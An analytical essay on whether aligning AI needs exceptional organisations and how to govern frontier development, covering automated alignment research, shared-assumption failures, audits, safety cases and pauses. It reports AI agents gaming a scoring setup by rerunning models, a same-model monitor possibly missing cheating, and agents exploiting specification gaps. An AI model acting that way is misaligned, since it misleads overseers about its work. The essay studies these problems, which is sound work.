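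The optimistic picture, in which alignment does not need exceptional organisations, still depends on a good deal of luck because it could be wrong in three ways. AI might go from human ability to far beyond it within months, before anybody has used the helpful systems. Even AI of human ability might develop dangerous goals of its own. A few misaligned systems might also do harm that many aligned ones could not prevent. Each of these may be less likely than not. But if they were independent and each had a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all three were false would be only 22%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be 51%.

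Greenblatt takes a position between the two, close to the weak claim. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more safety work could reduce it to about 7%.

### What automated researchers can and cannot check

Some alignment work already divides into parts that people can check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests, and all five agents could see the result before trying again.

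On each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed. If a model scored $b$ before training and $s$ after it, with 1 as a perfect score, that share is

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and his co-authors combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one test.

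According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less clear. The experimenters asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. However, the 85% is the best result from many attempts, while the 20% is an average over six people's ideas. The agents beat the best human idea for deception by only 20%. The researchers also could not see their results and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

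For known faults, then, developers can see failures, retry easily and recognise an improvement, and an organisation does not have to be exceptional to do that. The study also had good safeguards, including hidden test data and an AI monitor that read every method's code before the code ran. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance, and none of these produced a winning method. But the agents and the monitor were both Claude Opus 4.8, so both might have missed a trick that Opus 4.8 did not recognise as cheating.

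Correcting one fault can make another worse, so when Chen and his co-authors had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, it had to work on all ten together. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. In the main experiment, the trained models also became worse at following instructions, whichever of the ten faults they were trained to correct. The experimenters' check for lost abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points, so it could rule out only a large loss.

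The study leaves out the pessimists' main concerns. The experimenters chose measurable faults partly because flawed human judgement would do less damage there. But agents cannot work on a fault that nobody has a test for, and some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The experimenters also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

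*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the part of alignment work that nobody can score. Somebody has to decide what all the experiments together imply about whether the next system is safe, and the people who judge that decision may make the same mistakes. Later experiments eventually expose such errors in most sciences, but an AI developer may use the system before anybody has noticed them.

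In their example, ten research papers each give evidence that a system is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all rest on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 30% chance beforehand that the system is dangerous. A safe system always passes, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each paper's test. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of danger to about 0.04%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and a dangerous system would then pass every test, ten passes reduce it only to about 4%. That is roughly a hundred times higher, and no number of further papers with the same assumption would reduce it much.

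Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make this common-cause failure more likely, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that copies of one model share blind spots. Another is that training a model to win human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so dividing the work among several agents may create further problems.

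### Human judgement as part of the method

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, suggests that the technical problem of alignment is harder to separate from the organisation trying to solve it than the argument so far has implied. According to the paper, social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, but do not yet constrain AI systems in the same way. Developers also depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished model.

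Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in that judgement. People are biased and influenced by context, disagree about values, and have limited attention. They are also poor at working out what would have happened otherwise, and often lack the expertise to check an AI's work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that as AI systems produce longer and more complex work, the person checking it is fast becoming the weak link.

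These are mostly limits of individual supervisors, and neither paper shows that alignment needs an exceptional company. But a company decides how many people check a model's work, how long they have and whether they can consult a specialist. When Anthropic's reviewers dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training tasks, those tasks continued to influence the model. A badly organised review can therefore make a model less aligned, as well as leave existing misalignment undetected.

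### The fact in dispute

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the most dangerous failures will first appear in recognisable form in systems too weak to do irreversible harm. If they do, developers can learn from their mistakes, and an ordinary organisation may be good enough. Otherwise, developers have to get the answer right in advance, which makes the case for an exceptional organisation much stronger.

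Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", a capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal and a partial solution gives false confidence. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a system towards good behaviour once it is close enough, so developers can combine several partial solutions and survive some errors. Irving says nobody knows which world we are in, and that this may depend on how developers train and use their systems.

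The evidence so far fits either world. OpenAI's agents exploited unintended gaps, as one would expect in Adversaria, but people discovered this and repaired some of the gaps, as one would hope in Basinland. A more informative test would be for developers to choose alignment methods in advance and apply them unchanged to each stronger model. If the methods kept working, Basinland would become more likely, although they might still fail once models were clearly superhuman.

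Irving and Lau also point out that a developer could be in Basinland without knowing it. A developer that wrongly believed it could safely make mistakes would see the same encouraging test results as one that was right, so developers would face a difficult judgement even if alignment were easy.

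## What the evidence implies for governing AI development

Governments and developers have to choose rules before anyone knows which of Irving's two worlds they are in. Some rules, such as those that stop warnings from getting lost, are worth having whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. The larger choices, such as whether to halt the development of more capable AI, depend much more on how hard alignment is and on which version of the claim about organisations is true.

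In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and wanted one, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), there was no clear consensus on what it should contain. For now, the rules come from a few states, the European Union and the companies' own promises.

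### Checks that fail together

Safety staff are a weak check if their boss is the person who has promised a release date. Barkett and colleagues want them to report to somebody outside the product chain of command, and to be able to delay a model without product managers overruling them. That independence is hard to achieve. NASA set up a separate safety office after Challenger, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

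Outsiders should be harder to disable in this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They could then check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, he wrote in an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

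In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customers' data, and METR can complain publicly if Anthropic removes too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer.

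Evaluators inside the company can also see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), points out that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. The earlier arithmetic also supports it. In the 100-step project whose two checks shared a weakness, the chance of success would rise from 72% to 85% with an outside check that caught half of the remaining mistakes and that nothing inside the company could disable.

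Six people may be far too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic searched about 481 million records when it looked for further break-ins. Six people each reading one record a minute would need more than 600 working years to read that many, so they will have to leave most of the reading to AI models. If those are Anthropic's own models, the check will be less independent than it looks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

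Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks by law. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies mainly to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year and send the auditor's report to state officials, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires only a single audit, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

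OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The maximum fine she reports is $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the main group.

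The auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. NASA's managers mostly followed their own procedures even as the shuttle's O-rings were burning. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

Developers will also hire the people who audit them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her co-authors found that these auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory,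 and the factories polluted less. A government could use the same arrangement for AI audits without changing what the auditors look for.

### Warnings that do not travel

The Rogers Commission found no reply to Leon Ray's memos about the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues suggest that developers should record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it up by a route that bypasses the managers responsible for meeting the deadline. Somebody would then have to give reasons for the answer and sign them, though the answer might still be wrong.

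People also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and update them monthly on the company's response. Illinois will also require anonymous channels from 2028. A Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

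Whistleblower protections would help most in a case like the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did not tell the regulator about a catastrophic simulator result. They would have done little at OpenAI in June 2026, because they correct incentives and that lapse was mostly one of bounded rationality. The staff on call misjudged an alert, and there is no sign that anybody was afraid to speak. SB 53's protections are also limited to employees, so they would not cover the staff of a contractor such as Irregular.

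Warnings can also fail to reach other companies. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

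Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI, as well as a public investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which works independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. The United States had neither for AI in December 2026, although a new group of House members plans to examine the causes of AI incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If one developer had noticed the open connection in Irregular's tests and reported it to such a system, the others could have checked theirs.

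Illinois relies on deadlines. From 2028, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. But OpenAI and Anthropic took much longer to recognise their incidents than to report them, and a deadline that starts at recognition cannot shorten the delay before it.

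Penalties might lengthen the time it takes to find problems, because a company that expects a fine for what it finds has a reason not to search, like the boss Garicano and Rayo describe who prefers not to ask. No-fault reporting removes that reason but lets some careless companies off lightly. Aviation deals with this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from the protection, and a reporting system for AI could do the same.

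### Who has to prove what

On the eve of Challenger's launch, Lund found that he had to prove the rocket was not ready. A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use in a stated setting, and the work does not start without a convincing one. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should make such a case before they train a model.

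Suppose a developer wants to show that its agents cannot attack anybody during training. It could divide the claim into parts:

1. The agents have no route to the internet.
2. If they find one, a monitor will raise an alert.
3. The person who receives the alert will understand it and can stop the run.

The developer then has to supply evidence for each part, and somebody with the power to refuse has to read it. Anthropic and Irregular would probably have failed the first part, because neither had checked that the connection was closed. OpenAI would have had trouble with the third.

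No American law requires this. Illinois will make large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, which is long after training. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly.

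A safety case is only as good as the people who write and read it. Britain's Royal Air Force already had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. The case was meant to prevent the kind of false assurance that Vaughan found at NASA, but was itself an example of it.

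A case written before training has a further weakness, because its evidence has to come from earlier, weaker models. Relying on that evidence is reasonable if AI improves gradually, but the evidence would be least reliable in the sudden jump that pessimists fear. A reader also needs skill to notice when ten pieces of evidence all rest on one assumption, as in the example from Bowkis and colleagues.

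### Culture as a rule

Robinson argued when he left OpenAI that new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz agrees, because people determined to game a rule will find a way.

The European Union has tried to make organisational culture part of its AI rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained powers to enforce those duties in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

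Fieldwork on aircraft carriers supports the aim of letting staff stop work over safety concerns, since sailors could stop all flights without fear of punishment. It is less clear how a regulator could distinguish such a crew from the managers Jackall studied, who were experts at appearing to have the right attitude. NASA's plan to assess Boeing's culture did not prevent Starliner's later problems. Survey scores would become less informative once managers knew that officials would read them. An inspector might learn more by asking what happened to the last few employees who stopped an expensive training run over a false alarm.

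### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both.

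The committee may be the most useful layer because it lets safety staff and auditors bypass the managers in between, like the direct line from engineer to executive in the earlier example.

The accord is voluntary and does not appoint a common auditor or specify one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could sign it and then hire a lenient auditor. The four layers are not independent checks when the company that wants to release the model chooses the people in all of them. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

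The closest thing to such a law is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the Illinois law. In November one of the bill's two authors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text.

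Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one standard because state laws can contradict each other. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replies that states can test different approaches, and that even a three-year freeze on their laws would be "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both arguments in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The failure of the CDC's Covid-19 test supports Fiefia's argument, because a single federal rule had left the country with no alternative.

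### Regulators fail too

The CDC, the FDA and the FAA were all public bodies, and the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of its checking. A more recent example is the US Commerce Department, which controls the export to China of chips used to train AI. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 of these chips to Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then. Commerce agents also spent months investigating a Singapore-based company for suspected smuggling, until lawyers for Nvidia, which made the chips, contacted them and the case went to another department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure.

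Defenders of regulation can reply that a regulator does not have to be better run than the companies it watches, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model would release it 20% of the time, and a regulator would miss 60% of those releases. If their errors are independent, the risk of release falls to 12%. But if the developer becomes less careful because it expects the regulator to catch its mistakes, and would now release the model 35% of the time, the risk is 21%, slightly higher than with no regulator.

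In studies of civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana, closer monitoring of work that required judgement was associated with worse results. This is another reason for care in regulating AI development. A regulator that counts completed safety documents will get more of them, but producing them may take up the time of people who would otherwise have noticed something unusual.

### One project or several

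Some people want to move frontier AI development into a single national or international project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Others want a central project for safety reasons, so that developers do not have to race.

The safety argument for centralising AI development usually assumes the threshold claim, that only an exceptional organisation can succeed. If so, it is better to gather the best people in one place than to spread them over five companies that all fall short. But centralising a project does not by itself make it exceptional. Yudkowsky expects a merged project to inherit the weaker partner's standards, and in Weber and Camerer's experiment even a merger that nobody resisted slowed the work.

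Keeping several projects fits the weak claim better, provided the others can survive one developer's mistake. The right number also depends on what the projects are doing. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a good alignment method, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. But if each has an independent 80% chance of running a dangerous system safely, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 33%.

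The evidence suggests having many groups look for methods and very few run the most dangerous systems. The Manhattan Project similarly pursued competing methods under one command. For this to work, developers would have to share what they learned about safety. The few who ran the dangerous systems would need outside checks even more, because no other developer could expose their mistakes.

### Agreeing to slow down

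Amodei's September essay called for evaluators and for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. It also called for governments to seek an understanding with China while keeping advanced chips from it. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

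This plan assumes either the weak claim or a threshold that today's developers could reach fairly soon. The evidence on how quickly organisations improve is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its review of training tasks in about a month. But the Iowa hospitals that copied high-reliability organisations took about eight years, and the Indian textile plants later dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. An organisation can repair a procedure in a year or two, but it probably can't build a culture like an aircraft carrier crew's in that time.

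Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts the common assumption that rival companies could never agree to slow down. She notes that four of the people in the AI race, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one of them has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She asks whether, if they decided together that they wanted to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the agreement. She asks the same about China's leader, who also has an interest in not building something dangerous to his own country.

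Grace's April 2026 post raises good questions but offers no data, and events since then have partly supported her. After Amodei's essay, Altman publicly agreed on the need to slow down and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Statements like these help create the common knowledge that stuck groups in the weakest-link game lacked. The small number of companies also helps. With four rivals and stakes like those in the original experiment, each company would have to be about 84% confident in each of the others, compared with 95% in a group of 15.

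Her argument works best if every leader would rather stop together than race, because the problem is then coordination. If some would rather continue while the others stop, the problem is incentives, and talking will not be enough. Amodei considers a pause undesirable, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that the industry does not need to slow down. Amodei also notes that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. Embedded evaluators could also help by giving each company some evidence that the others were keeping their word.

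Slowing down AI development has drawbacks. If AI speeds up medical research, a delay means some people will die whom earlier treatments would have saved. A delay may also let a less careful developer catch up. A rough way to weigh these harms against the risk of catastrophe is to measure a catastrophe in years of lost benefits. If it would destroy 100 years of benefits from AI, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People who expect the benefits to last for millennia should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. People who think a delay would let a reckless rival take the lead may not expect it to reduce the risk at all.

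### A halt

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, is campaigning for a halt to all frontier development, which its director hopes would give Congress time to write good laws, according to AP. Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue development. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

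A halt to AI development follows most naturally from the strict claim, or from a threshold that no existing organisation can reach soon. People who accept only the weak claim can also support a halt if they think the remaining risk is too high. But anyone who thinks real organisations coordinate too badly to align AI has to explain how they could coordinate well enough to stop its development everywhere, perhaps for decades.

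The best answer is that stopping AI development is an easier kind of problem. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors could divide the work by site and would know what to look for. If they found a breach early, they could shut it down before it did harm. The Commerce Department's record with chips shows that even this would be difficult, and it would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

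To end a temporary halt, somebody would also have to decide that alignment methods had become good enough, after years in which nobody had been allowed to build the systems those methods were meant for. Researchers would have had more time to prepare, but the decision would rest on much the same kind of evidence that developers judge now.
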